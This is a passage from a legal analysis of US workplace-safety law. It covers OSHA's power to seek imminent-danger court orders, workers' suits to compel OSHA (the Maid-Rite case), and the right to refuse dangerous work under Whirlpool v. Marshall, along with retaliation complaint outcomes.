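Reich remembers the end of the case differently. He wrote that the company responded to his visit by announcing that it would close the plant, putting 1,100 people out of work, and that he told his lawyers to drop the emergency order if the plant stayed open. There may have been a bargain, but according to the department's brief, it lost in court, so a bargain cannot be the whole explanation. A company that employs a thousand people can pressure the government in a way that a small trenching contractor cannot, and a Secretary may give in even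 if the law is on his side.

### What the judge can order, and for how long

If the government proves an imminent danger, the judge can shut the site or issue a much narrower order. Such an order might close one trench on a large site or, as Reich wanted at Dayton, let work continue with a particular safeguard.

An order that keeps people out must still let in those who are fixing the danger, such as a crew installing shoring. Section 13 also makes an exception for continuous processes, which run day and night and are difficult to stop. If a glass furnace goes cold, for instance, the molten glass inside hardens and can ruin the furnace. Enough people can stay to keep the process capable of resuming normal work without a complete stop, or to shut it down in a safe and orderly way if it has to stop completely. This protects the employer's property and can also protect lives, since abandoning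 a chemical reactor in mid-reaction could be more dangerous than the original hazard.

The people who stay still face some risk. The section doesn't limit how many can stay or what they may do, so the judge has to set those limits in the order. Otherwise, an employer might call most of the ordinary production crew necessary.

An order issued without notice to the employer can last at most five days. The usual limit under Rule 65 is fourteen days, and a judge can extend it for good cause, so Congress gave employers in these cases considerably more protection than other defendants get. The five-day limit does not apply if the employer had notice, so the department may do better to telephone the company's lawyers and get a short hearing the same afternoon, if the workers can safely wait that long.

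Five days is enough to put shoring in most trenches, but it is a short time if the hazard involves hundreds of machines or the employer refuses to fix anything. In those cases, the government has to get a longer-lasting preliminary injunction before the first order runs out, and the employer's lawyers can challenge the government's evidence. If the judge hasn't granted the injunction by the fifth day, the crew can legally go back to work beside the same hazard.

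### ALJ Home Improvement, 2022–23

The department did better with ALJ Home Improvement, a New York roofing company, although this was hardly an emergency case either. ALJ employees fell to their deaths in 2019 and 2022. The second fall was on or about February 8, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. That August, an OSHA inspector visited a house under construction in Ho-Ho-Kus, New Jersey, and saw several ALJ workers on a steep roof without fall protection, according to the US Department of Labor.

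OSHA investigated the company eight times between 2019 and 2023 and issued 24 willful citations, according to Roofing Contractor's *Dept. of Labor's Court Order Requires NY Contractor to Provide Safety Equipment*. Citations work particularly badly against a firm like this because a crew may finish a roof in a few days and move to another town. By the time OSHA has cited the company for one site, the workers may already be in danger at the next.

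In May 2023, ALJ and its owner, Jose Lema, signed a settlement with OSHA over willful citations from 2021 and promised extra precautions. On October 23, the US Department of Labor announced that it had obtained a consent injunction, a court order whose terms the company had accepted. The order includes a finding that ALJ was putting workers in imminent danger of death or serious harm by letting them work on roofs without fall protection. The announcement does not cite section 13 or give a filing date, but the finding is worded much like that section.

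The injunction turned the promises in the settlement into court orders. ALJ had to provide fall protection at all its sites and tell OSHA about future jobs. It also had to give its supervisors 30 hours of safety training and its other employees 10, and hire a safety consultant to inspect the work. Because the order applied at every site, OSHA no longer had to start a new case at each one. The order was probably more useful than closing a single site would have been, but it came fourteen months after the New Jersey inspection and twenty months after the second death. Lema pleaded guilty in February 2024 to criminal charges over that death.

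### If the employer disobeys the judge

If ALJ or Lema broke the agreement, the department could ask the court to hold them in contempt. This is the main advantage of a court order over OSHA's posted notice, but OSHA first has to find out that the employer has disobeyed, and the department's lawyers then have to go back to the judge and prove it.

The first penalty may also be small. In January 2024, a federal court held a Nebraska roofing contractor in contempt after he stalled an OSHA investigation for nearly a year. The court fined him $100 for each day he continued to withhold documents, according to OSHA's *Federal court holds Nebraska contractor in contempt, orders daily fine* (2024). At that rate, the fines would take about four and a half years to reach OSHA's current maximum penalty for one willful violation. That case was about paperwork, and a judge would probably be far less patient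 with a contractor who had sent a crew back into a trench. The judge could set a much larger fine or jail the contractor until he obeyed, which OSHA cannot do itself.

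## When OSHA does not act: workers' suits to compel it

Section 13(d), enacted in 1970, lets workers sue if the Secretary of Labor "arbitrarily or capriciously fails to seek relief", meaning that the Secretary has no good reason for not asking a judge for an order. Any worker who may be injured as a result, or the workers' representative, can sue for mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a legal duty. They can file in the federal district where the danger is, in the district where the employer has its main office, or in Washington, D.C.

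### What a worker could win

The worker sues the Secretary, not the employer. Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a free-market legal group, describes the suit as an attempt to force both to act. Workers do hope for that, but a win mainly produces an order telling the Secretary to go to court. The Secretary then has to file a petition against the employer, and a judge has to decide whether to grant it. If the crew at the unsupported trench won a mandamus case, they would still need that second order to keep anyone out of the trench.

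To win, the worker must prove that an imminent danger exists and that the Secretary's failure to act on it was arbitrary or capricious. Five former senior officials of the US Department of Labor, two of whom had headed OSHA, explained this test in their *Brief of Amici Curiae, Former Senior Officials* (2022). Courts usually give an agency a good deal of latitude on the second point, but the former officials cited a ruling that allows less when lives are at stake.

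A judge who has found an imminent danger in the worker's case would presumably be receptive to the Secretary's petition. But the employer would not have been a party to the worker's case, so it could dispute the danger from the beginning. It would also face government lawyers who had not wanted to bring the petition.

Section 13(d) also allows "such further relief as may be appropriate", a phrase the Act does not explain. Workers might use it to ask for a proper inspection, for example. Nobody seems to have tested section 13(d) in court for fifty years. When workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant sued, the US Department of Labor told the court in its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (July 2020) that no judge had ever granted mandamus under the section.

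### The complaint about Maid-Rite

Maid-Rite Specialty Foods packs frozen meat portions in Dunmore, Pennsylvania. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 was spreading quickly through American meat plants, where people work close together for long shifts. One Maid-Rite worker wrote to OSHA, "I'm scared to go to work everyday".

Three others complained through Justice at Work, a nonprofit legal group, and later sued under the name Jane Doe. They said in Justice at Work's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2022) that Maid-Rite had handed out masks only three times, kept people shoulder to shoulder on the production line, and introduced a bonus that workers lost if they stayed home sick. In April, OSHA and the Centers for Disease Control had advised meat plants to do roughly the opposite, including spacing workers six feet apart where feasible.

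Justice at Work sent OSHA a written complaint on May 19, alleging an imminent danger and asking for an immediate investigation. But OSHA itself decides whether a complaint gets the quick inspection reserved for imminent dangers, as an OSHA manager later testified in *Jane Does I, II, III, et al. v. Eugene Scalia*, a case decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. The local office treated this complaint as an ordinary one. Two days later it wrote to Maid-Rite, giving the company a week to reply. It opened a formal investigation on June 2, and the inspector visited on July 9, 51 days after the complaint.

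OSHA told Maid-Rite about the inspection the day before, and later said it had done so to protect its own staff from the virus. The workers' lawyers thought the notice gave the company time to make the plant look better than it usually did. They also pointed out that OSHA had worried about an inspector who would walk through once, yet found no imminent danger to the people who worked there every day. The comparison is embarrassing for OSHA, but it doesn't prove much, because an agency can sensibly take an easy precaution against a risk too small to be an imminent danger under section 13.

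The inspector found many workstations two to three feet apart with no barriers between them, according to Justice at Work. Maid-Rite was giving out fresh masks about every two weeks. But OSHA's managers pointed to face shields, temperature checks, staggered breaks and extra hand sanitizer, and noted that the plant had reported no cases for more than a month. They and the inspector concluded that there was no imminent danger.

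The workers' lawyers described a far worse situation, telling the court in Justice at Work's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Delay* (2020) that the virus had already spread among half the workforce. Both accounts may be true, since a plant can have a large outbreak in April and few new cases by July. If so, OSHA's case for a court order was strongest before the inspector arrived, and its decision not to seek one was much easier to defend by the time of the visit.

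### The suit and its dismissal

The workers sued the Secretary and OSHA on July 22, 2020. They asked the judge to make OSHA seek an order against Maid-Rite, disclose its correspondence with the company, and inspect the plant. They apparently did not know that OSHA had inspected the plant thirteen days earlier.

Judge Malachy Mannion moved quickly at first, refusing the department's request to postpone the hearing and holding it on July 31. Both sides then filed more briefs, and the case was still undecided on December 2, when OSHA closed its investigation without issuing a citation. Its regional administrator upheld that decision in January. Mannion dismissed the suit on March 30, 2021, eight months after the workers filed what they called an emergency petition.

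He held that workers can sue under section 13(d) only if an OSHA inspector has found an imminent danger and recommended going to court, and the Secretary has arbitrarily rejected the recommendation. No inspector had done so at Maid-Rite. He did not decide whether the plant was dangerous or whether OSHA had behaved reasonably.

Mannion wrote that he had "serious concerns" about whether OSHA was doing its duty, given how long it had taken. He agreed that his reading left workers with no apparent remedy if an inspector wrongly found no danger or took too long to find one. He said only Congress could provide a remedy. He added that workers could still refuse the work, though this was no substitute for a court order.

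### Whether an inspector has to agree first

Section 13(d) does not mention inspectors. Mannion inferred the need for an inspector's finding from the section as a whole, relying on the inspector's duty in section 13(c) to announce a recommendation of court action and on the reference in section 13(d) to relief "under this section". He concluded that the process starts with the inspector's finding, so until there is one, the Secretary has made no decision for a court to review. In 1977, the Fifth Circuit appeals court had similarly described the workers' suit as a response to the Secretary's failure to seek relief "requested by the OSHA inspector". But that case was about a different issue, and the judges had no reason to choose their words with this dispute in mind.

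The Department of Labor also argued that without a trained inspector to screen out weak claims, people who disagreed with OSHA's conclusions would file an "avalanche" of suits. Defending those suits would take OSHA's staff away from inspections.

The workers answered that a person can fail to do something without making a decision about it. If OSHA ignores a complaint about a burning building, it has failed to seek relief. They also argued that where Congress wanted an inspection to come first, as it did for citations, it wrote "upon inspection or investigation", and that section 13(d) has no similar wording. They read section 13(c) as a duty to warn people, with no bearing on who can sue. They added that it would have been odd for Congress to put the inspector third if it had meant section 13 to describe a sequence of steps.

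The former senior officials added that "the Secretary" in this Act means the whole department. Another section authorizes "the Secretary" to present credentials at a factory and inspect it, which no Secretary of Labor does personally. On the officials' reading, the Secretary has failed to act when an inspector wrongly finds no danger and his manager closes the file. They imagined a tired, badly trained inspector who glances at a dangerous chemical spill and declares it safe. Under Mannion's reading, the workers beside the spill could not sue, however careless the inspector had been. They also could not sue if he had followed an improper instruction from above never to call that kind of hazard imminent.

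The workers alleged something close to that last example. Their representative said an OSHA manager had told her office by phone that OSHA would not treat any COVID-19 complaint as an imminent danger. The manager testified that there was no such policy and that she judged each case on its facts, and Mannion believed her.

The workers' argument is stronger. They must prove both a real danger and an arbitrary failure to act, which already protects OSHA from suits by people who merely disagree with it. The fear of an avalanche of suits is harder to dismiss than the former officials suggested. They pointed to the lack of past suits, but a court victory could have changed that by showing workers and unions that such a suit can succeed. Fisher Phillips warned its employer clients of this in *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief for Workplace Safety*. Even so, Congress accepted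 some risk of extra litigation when it let workers sue.

### The Third Circuit's ruling

The workers appealed to the Third Circuit federal appeals court (No. 21-2057). There the department dropped the argument that had won it the case, telling the judges that, "after due consideration", the Secretary had concluded that workers do not need a rejected recommendation before they sue. In *Jane Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023), the court called this choice wise but did not rule on the question.

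Instead, on January 31, 2023, it upheld the dismissal on a different ground. A judge must dismiss a section 13(d) claim once the department has completed its enforcement proceedings against the employer, and OSHA completed its proceedings against Maid-Rite when it decided not to issue a citation.

The reasoning starts with section 13(b), which lets a court restrain a danger only "pending the outcome of an enforcement proceeding". After the proceeding ends, the Secretary has no power to seek an order, so he cannot have failed to seek one, and a court cannot tell him to. The workers accepted that it was too late for an injunction but argued that they could still get "further relief". The judges replied that the phrase covers only relief that goes with an injunction, and that Congress would not have used such vague words to create a general right to challenge OSHA's decisions. The department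 had first argued that the case was moot, but the judges found a live dispute over what the section meant and decided it against the workers.

This fits the wording of section 13(b), but it oddly makes workers' right to sue depend on whether OSHA issues a citation. If an employer contests a citation, the proceeding can last for years, and workers can sue throughout. But if OSHA investigates the same hazard and wrongly finds nothing to cite, they lose the right to sue when it closes the file. OSHA, the defendant, can therefore end the suit by finishing its own investigation. The workers' lawyers objected that this removes the remedy when people most need it. The Third Circuit acknowledged that the remedy would be available only in limited circumstances but thought Congress had intended that.

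A court may have very little time to rule, because OSHA can decide against a citation well before its six-month limit. At Maid-Rite, the investigation ended a little over four months after the suit was filed. A judge could rule in that time if he treated the case as an emergency throughout, but Mannion, despite holding a hearing within nine days, did not rule before the investigation ended. If the hazard continues, workers can complain to OSHA again, which might allow a new suit. One of the Jane Does and Justice at Work did complain again, and OSHA again declined to cite the company.

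The opinion also leaves unclear what happens if OSHA rejects a complaint without investigating. The judges said that workers can sue only while an enforcement proceeding is pending, and without an investigation there may never be one.

### What this means for someone in danger now

The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to consider the question, and courts elsewhere could decide it differently. Mannion's rule about inspectors doesn't bind other judges, though the department would have to justify arguing for that rule again.

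If another judge adopted Mannion's rule, workers whose complaint OSHA had ignored could do nothing under section 13(d) except keep asking for an inspection. If an inspector came and agreed with them, they would have to wait for his superiors to overrule him before they could sue. OSHA's finding would then be good evidence of the danger, but the workers would also have to show that the refusal to sue was arbitrary. Justice at Work noted that the department has successfully kept documents about its decisions to sue confidential.

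If OSHA's inaction is enough to allow a suit, workers can file as soon as it becomes unreasonable. A judge would have to decide when that point came, and might start from OSHA's own next-day deadline for inspections. The workers would need a lawyer and would have to prove the danger without an inspector's power to enter and take measurements. A suit is feasible for a persistent hazard such as crowding on a production line, but it would rarely help the crew in the trench, who would need two court orders before the end of the shift.

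Workers also have few other ways into court. In 2020, employees of another meat company, Smithfield Foods, sued it directly under state law in a federal court in Missouri. The judge left the matter to OSHA, reasoning that if the agency did not act quickly, the workers could get emergency relief under section 13(d) of the OSH Act.

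## The right to refuse dangerous work and Whirlpool v. Marshall

A worker who can't get OSHA or a judge to act before the shift starts can still refuse the dangerous task. The OSH Act doesn't mention this right, but Section 11(c) forbids employers to punish workers for using "any right afforded by" the Act. In the 1970s the Secretary of Labor issued a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), under which those rights sometimes include refusing a task that threatens death or serious injury. Employers argued that Congress had deliberately withheld such a right, and two federal appeals courts agreed. The Supreme Court settled the question in 1980 in Whirlpool v. Marshall, a case about a wire screen in an Ohio factory.

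### The screen in Marion, Ohio

Whirlpool made household appliances in Marion and moved the parts around the plant on overhead conveyors. Parts sometimes fell off, so the company put up a horizontal wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) describes how maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing fallen parts from the screen and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step onto the mesh itself.

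Several workers had fallen partway through the mesh, and one had dropped to the floor and survived. In 1973 the company began installing heavier wire. It had not finished by June 28, 1974, when a maintenance worker fell to his death in an area that still had the old mesh. Whirlpool then made some repairs and forbade maintenance workers to step on either the mesh or the frames. They had to stand on mobile platforms instead and pull the parts off with hooks, which was more awkward.

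On July 7, two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that they still thought the screen was unsafe. He disagreed, but he let them inspect the screen with their foreman and point out the places that needed repair. The company's response did not satisfy them, and on July 9 they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the local OSHA office. He gave them a name and number and told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer spoke to an OSHA official later that day.

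The next night, the two men reported for their shift at 10:45. Their foreman walked on some of the frames and then told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's new rule. When they refused, he sent them to the personnel office, where they had to clock out and lose six hours' pay. Whirlpool also put written reprimands in their files. Both men went back to work the following day. A little over a month later, the Secretary of Labor sued the company on their behalf, asking for the lost pay and the removal of the reprimands.

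OSHA had also investigated the fatal fall. Its citation required Whirlpool to correct the screen immediately and proposed a $600 penalty. The Commission upheld the citation nearly five years after the accident, too late to help Deemer and Cornwell, who had to decide what to do in one evening. It then gave the company six more months to fix the screen. Whirlpool may well have replaced the mesh long before that, since it had already started, but no final order required it to do so during that time.

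### What a worker has to show

Under the regulation, workers generally have no right under the OSH Act to walk off the job because conditions may be unsafe. Employers ordinarily fix a hazard once they hear about it, and if they don't, the worker can ask OSHA to inspect. The right to refuse is an exception for cases in which that process would take too long. OSHA's investigators apply five conditions, all of which the worker must meet. The head of the agency's whistleblower office lists them in a memorandum, *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016).

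First, the worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury. The worker doesn't have to be right, but a reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger. Deemer and Cornwell met this condition easily, since a colleague had fallen through the same kind of mesh twelve days earlier. OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about whether the danger must be imminent. According to Garrahan's checklist for investigators, the risk "need not be 'imminent'". But on its page *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the agency tells workers that they must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists. A cautious worker should assume that the danger must be imminent.

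Second, the refusal must be in good faith, so a worker can't use a hazard as an excuse to get out of an unpleasant job. The trial judge found that the two men were genuinely afraid, and their complaints over the previous three days made that easy to believe.

Third, the worker must have had no reasonable alternative. Investigators ask whether the worker could have done a different task, or easily done the same one more safely. This question was harder at Whirlpool because the company had a safer method, the platforms and hooks. But the foreman had told the men to do their usual work on the old screen, and the judge found that they had no realistic choice but to refuse. If the contractor at the unsupported trench offers a worker a safe job on the surface for the afternoon, the worker should take it.

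OSHA and the Supreme Court describe the fourth condition, lack of time, differently. The regulation requires that there be too little time to "eliminate the danger" through the government's ordinary procedures. In the Court's summary, the worker lacks the time or opportunity either to get the employer to fix the problem or to "apprise OSHA of the danger". Read literally, that summary could count against Deemer, who had told OSHA about the screen the day before. The justices did not have to resolve this because Whirlpool had not asked them to review the finding that the refusal satisfied the regulation.

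OSHA's guidance doesn't fully resolve the difference. Under Garrahan's memorandum, investigators ask whether the worker called OSHA and, if not, whether there was a reasonable chance to. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* instead makes the test whether an agency had time to inspect, and also covers cases in which an inspection has already happened. A worker at the trench with a mobile phone can reach OSHA in ten minutes but may not see an inspector until the next day. The regulation's wording favors the worker in that situation, because calling OSHA does not itself make the trench safe. Still, anyone who has time to call should do so.

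Finally, the worker must first have asked the employer to correct the danger, if possible. Deemer and Cornwell had done so at two meetings.

The trial judge agreed with the two men on the facts but ruled against them because he thought the Secretary had no power to issue the regulation. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed his ruling, creating a conflict with the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the regulation in 1977.

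### The case against the regulation

The Fifth Circuit's case concerned Jimmy Simpson, an ironworker who connected steel beams on tall buildings for the Daniel Construction Company. No court had yet heard evidence, so the judges had to assume that the government could prove its account. According to that account, Simpson was working 150 feet up when the wind grew strong enough to endanger his life. He and his crew came down. A foreman ordered them back up, Simpson refused, and the company fired him.

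Judge Clark (1977), in *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc*, wrote for the majority that the Act gave Simpson no protection. He pointed out that the government can stop an imminent danger only after the department decides an inspection is justified, the inspector recommends court action, the Secretary agrees, and a judge finds the danger real. The worker's role is to report the hazard and help the inspector. The regulation let the worker act on his own without any of those four judgments.

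Clark also relied on what Congress had rejected in 1970. Congress had refused to let inspectors issue administrative shutdown orders, and he thought the regulation gave ordinary workers equivalent authority. It had also dropped the "strike with pay" clause, which Clark took as a sign that members feared workers would abuse a right to leave. He conceded that the clause literally covered dangers to health rather than safety, but thought its "wholesale rejection" showed a broader concern. He wrote that a worker who misused the right to refuse could "disrupt or cripple an employer's business".

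Judge Wisdom dissented. He said that under the majority's rule, until a district court issued an injunction, Simpson would have had to either stay on the steel, however strong the wind became, or lose his job. Congress had expected workers to live with the Act's procedures, he wrote, but "I cannot believe that it required workers to die for them." He could find no clause that made those procedures a worker's only protection.

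Clark's four judgments accurately describe how the government stops an employer, but that doesn't mean a worker needs the same four before he can refuse to go out on a beam. The comparison with an inspector's order works only if a refusal has roughly the same effect as such an order, which was the main point in dispute when the question reached the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court's answer

Justice Potter Stewart wrote for a unanimous Court on February 26, 1980. He agreed with much of what Clark had said. The Act sets out detailed procedures for imminent dangers, and the Court expected them to protect workers in most cases. The Secretary was also "obviously correct" that there is no general right to walk out. But sometimes an employer orders a worker to do something deadly and there is no time to use the procedures. The Act doesn't specify whether such a worker must rely on them at the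 risk of his life, and the Secretary had used his rulemaking power to fill that gap.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons in support of the Secretary of Labor's rule protecting workers who refuse dangerous work. The first was that the Act is meant to prevent deaths and "does not wait for an employee to die or become injured." It would be strange for such a law to stop a worker with no other reasonable choice from leaving a place he reasonably believes is highly dangerous. The second was the general duty clause, which requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognized deadly hazards. Inspectors cannot always be in every workplace, and a right to refuse gives workers the benefit of that duty when no inspector is there.

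These reasons alone can't decide the case, because they would support almost any measure that saves lives, including the shutdown orders that Congress rejected. So the case depended on whether Congress had also rejected a right to refuse dangerous work.

Whirlpool's first argument was about the "strike with pay" clause in Dominick Daniels's bill. Under that clause, an employer or a group of workers could ask the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare whether a substance in the workplace was toxic. If it was, then after 60 days the employer could not expose workers to toxic concentrations unless it told them of the danger and gave them suitable protective equipment. Workers exposed without that warning and equipment could stay away from the hazard on full pay.

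The Court thought this had little bearing on a man in immediate danger on a wire screen. It reasoned that the dropped clause, which applied only after 60 days, would have been no use in an emergency, so Congress had decided nothing about emergencies by dropping it. Stewart also found that when members of Congress discussed leaving dangerous work, they almost always meant leaving with pay. Harrison Williams, for instance, had told the Senate that his committee preferred to let workers request inspections, "rather than raising a possibility for endless disputes" over who could walk off with full pay. The regulation, by contrast, does not require employers to pay workers who refuse.

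Clark had read the same speech as a choice of inspections over walkouts of any kind. The speech gives this reading some support, since Daniels told the House that he was strengthening enforcement "instead of making provisions for employees" whose employers did not keep them safe. But he was explaining why he had removed a clause about pay. Federal labor law already let workers walk out over dangerous conditions in some circumstances, and at least one member had mentioned that law during the debates. If Congress had wanted to forbid unpaid refusals too, it would probably have addressed the rights workers already had.

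Stewart added that in 1977 Congress had passed a mine safety law with a similar ban on retaliation, and the committee report on that law said the ban protected miners who refused unsafe work. The report can't prove what Congress meant in 1970, but it is slightly better evidence than later reports usually are, because two of the senators who discussed the point, Williams and Jacob Javits, had worked on the Senate's 1970 bill.

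### Whether workers got a power that inspectors lack

Whirlpool's other argument was harder to answer. Congress had refused to let a trained government inspector close part of a plant for even 72 hours. Whirlpool argued that Congress therefore would not have let an untrained worker, with a personal interest in the outcome, do much the same thing for as long as he liked.

The Court answered that members of Congress had objected to officials closing a business without a judge's approval, and to the government taking sides between unions and employers. A private worker who stays off a screen raises neither problem. He can't order the employer to fix the screen or order anyone else out of the area. He also risks being fired if a court later decides he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. In the Court's view, the regulation did not "remotely resemble" the powers Congress had rejected.

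At the trench, an inspector's shutdown order would have applied to the whole crew, including anyone willing to take the risk, and the contractor could not have brought in replacements. A worker who refuses gets only himself out, and the contractor can send somebody else down five minutes later. The second worker may be less experienced or need the money more.

However, the Court was too quick to dismiss the practical effect of a group refusal. Simpson's whole crew came down from the steel. If they had all stayed down, the job would have stopped as if an inspector had closed it, at least until the company found another crew, and no judge would have been involved. Clark's worry about disruption is realistic for work that only a few specialists can do. But the regulation didn't create this risk, because employers already faced lawful walkouts over safety in 1970. It also protects only workers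 who reasonably believe they could be killed or badly hurt.

Whirlpool was right that the regulation lets a worker act first and have a judge review the decision later, a power Congress had denied inspectors. But an inspector who closes a plant by mistake causes the owner a loss he had no chance to contest, while a worker who refuses by mistake deprives the employer of one person's labor for a while. If the worker needed a judge's approval first, he would bear the risk himself by standing on the screen in the meantime, and if he was right about the danger, he could be killed before the court ruled.

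Another federal law, under which OSHA handles retaliation complaints from railroad workers, comes much closer to what Whirlpool feared. These workers can refuse dangerous work in much the same way, but the law also protects them if they refuse to authorize the use of track or safety equipment that presents an imminent hazard. Such a refusal can keep the track out of service for everyone, much like a red tag.

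### Whether the decision survives Loper Bright

The Court upheld the regulation partly because, as Stewart wrote, the Secretary's view was "entitled to deference" as long as it was a reasoned and supportable reading of the Act. He cited *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case on how much weight judges should give an agency's legal opinion. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. It overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 case that had required them to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law. An employer might now argue that *Whirlpool* used a method the Court has abandoned.

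That argument would probably fail. *Loper Bright* left *Skidmore* in place, so a judge can still give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Stewart's wording was more deferential than that. He asked whether the regulation was a "permissible gloss" on the Act, which is much like the test the Court adopted in *Chevron* four years later. But he also examined the Act's purpose and history himself. And the Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening past decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, so it would be odd to treat *Whirlpool*, which never relied on *Chevron*, any worse. Lower courts must follow *Whirlpool* in any case, unless the Supreme Court overrules it.

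A future Secretary of Labor is a more likely threat. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act permits this regulation, not that the Act requires it. If the Labor Department withdrew it, a worker would have to persuade a judge to infer the right from a statute that never mentions it, and many judges today are less willing than Stewart was to fill gaps in a law by looking at its purpose. *Whirlpool* also would not clearly protect a broader regulation, such as one that guaranteed pay. The regulation's current text was still in force in January 2025, according to the copy of the federal regulations on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

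### What a refusal costs the worker

A worker has to apply the five conditions on the spot, perhaps with a foreman shouting at him, and an investigator and possibly a judge will apply them again months later with photographs and witness statements. Deemer and Cornwell could point to a recent death and a record of complaints. A laborer on his first day at the trench has neither, and may not know enough about soil to explain why he is frightened.

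A worker can also lose protection by leaving at the wrong time. OSHA advises workers on its website to ask the employer to fix the hazard or assign other work, to say they won't do the job until it is fixed, and to stay at the site until the employer orders them to leave. Daniel Sweigart, a Pennsylvania worker, wrote to President Reagan in 1983 after OSHA turned down his complaint against the drug company Parke-Davis. Replying on the President's behalf, OSHA (1983) told him that nothing in the regulation lets a worker leave the workplace to file a complaint. OSHA contrasted this with staying at work, telling the employer about the hazard (in his case, something to do with water), and then being fired for refusing to face it.

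The Supreme Court said that the reprimands were clearly discrimination, but it left the trial court to decide whether withholding the six hours' wages was too. Stewart wrote that an employer discriminates only by treating a worker less favorably than others in a similar position. If Whirlpool normally paid nobody for hours they didn't work, it could argue that it had treated the two men like everyone else. But if it usually found other tasks for workers who couldn't do their normal job, sending these two home looks more like punishment. Wisdom, who wanted to uphold the regulation, thought that a worker apparently had no right to pay while refusing. A worker living from one paycheck to the next may therefore go back up on the screen even if he is confident of winning in court.

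The regulation also covers only danger to the worker who refuses. It does not protect a worker who is safe himself but thinks the task could kill people outside the plant, and an engineer at an AI company would usually be in that position. Separate federal laws protect truck drivers and seafarers who refuse work because they reasonably fear serious injury to the public.

### What happens to complaints of retaliation

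If the employer punishes a refusal, the worker has 30 days to complain to OSHA. *Stand Up Without Fear* (Tulli, Rosenthal and Rabinowitz, 2020), a guide for workers from the nonprofit OSH Law Project, advises filing even if the facts are still unclear, because a worker can amend a complaint later but usually can't file one after the deadline. OSHA investigates, and if it finds that the employer broke the law, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue. The worker can't sue under section 11(c). If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker has 15 days to ask the agency's whistleblower office in Washington for a review.

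In successful suits, courts have ordered employers to rehire workers, give them back pay, and cover costs such as medical bills and job searches. Courts can also add punitive damages. But OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* lists no power to reinstate a worker while the case is pending. It also says the suit requires proof that the employer would not have punished the worker if not for the protected activity. Tulli and colleagues attribute Section 11(c)'s weak procedure to its age. It was one of the first provisions of its kind, and later whistleblower laws commonly allow private suits, temporary reinstatement and longer deadlines.

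OSHA has also misapplied the refusal rule. Garrahan described a laborer whose employer told him to drive a forklift, which he said he had never been trained to do. He refused and was fired about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency, without first asking whether he'd had time. It did the same with the complaint of a pipefitter who stopped welding when the lights went out. In fiscal year 2014, about 22 percent of the cases discussed at the agency's internal review meetings involved a possible misuse of the rule. Those meetings presumably dealt with the difficult cases, so the error rate across all complaints was probably lower.

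Under the memorandum, the five conditions apply only to the refusal itself. Section 11(c) separately protects a worker who complains to a manager about a hazard, and most people complain before they refuse. If the employer then fires the worker for insubordination, OSHA has to consider whether the complaint was the real reason, even if the refusal does not meet the conditions. This is another reason for a worker at the trench to tell the contractor plainly what is wrong before declining to go down.

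OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal year 2014, and 138 the following year, because it judged the worker's refusal unprotected. These were under 4 percent of the section 11(c) complaints that it closed without a full investigation. The figures leave out refusals that OSHA investigated fully and those that ended when the employer fixed the hazard, so they don't measure how often workers use the right, but they contain no sign of the widespread walkouts that Clark feared.

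The outcomes of full investigations are available only for all section 11(c) cases together. The table adds up six years of figures from OSHA.

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 105 | 0.8% |
| Settled | 3,443 | 26.6% |
| Dismissed | 6,966 | 53.8% |
| Worker withdrew | 2,443 | 18.9% |

In fiscal year 2023, OSHA found for the worker in 12 of 2,688 cases. That count understates how often workers got something, because an employer who expects to lose has good reason to settle first, and about a quarter of workers got a settlement that year. The figures don't show how much the settlements were worth, so a worker who got a few weeks' pay counts the same as one who got the job back.

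The pandemic strained the system further. The National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, counted 1,744 retaliation complaints related to COVID-19 between April and August 9, 2020. OSHA dismissed or closed 54 percent of them without an investigation and had resolved 2 percent by the end of the period. Judging OSHA by the 2 percent is a little unfair, since few investigations of any kind finish within four months. The share closed without an investigation is more worrying, although some of those complaints may have been late or outside OSHA's authority.

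More recently, OSHA has worked through some of its backlog. It reported in its budget request that the average open investigation was 151 days old at the end of fiscal year 2025, down from more than 180 a year earlier. That average covers investigations under all 25 whistleblower laws the agency then enforced. For section 11(c) cases, the average wait for an internal review fell from 332 days to 85. Still, five months is a long time to go without wages, and the department's lawyers may not have looked at the case by then.

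The agency has had to do this with fewer whistleblower staff, down from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. For fiscal year 2027 the Labor Department proposed moving 38 of the 114, and responsibility for every whistleblower law except section 11(c), to a new office. OSHA says this would let it concentrate on safety cases. But it would lose a third of its investigative staff and only about 30 percent of its complaints, so each remaining employee would have slightly more complaints to handle.

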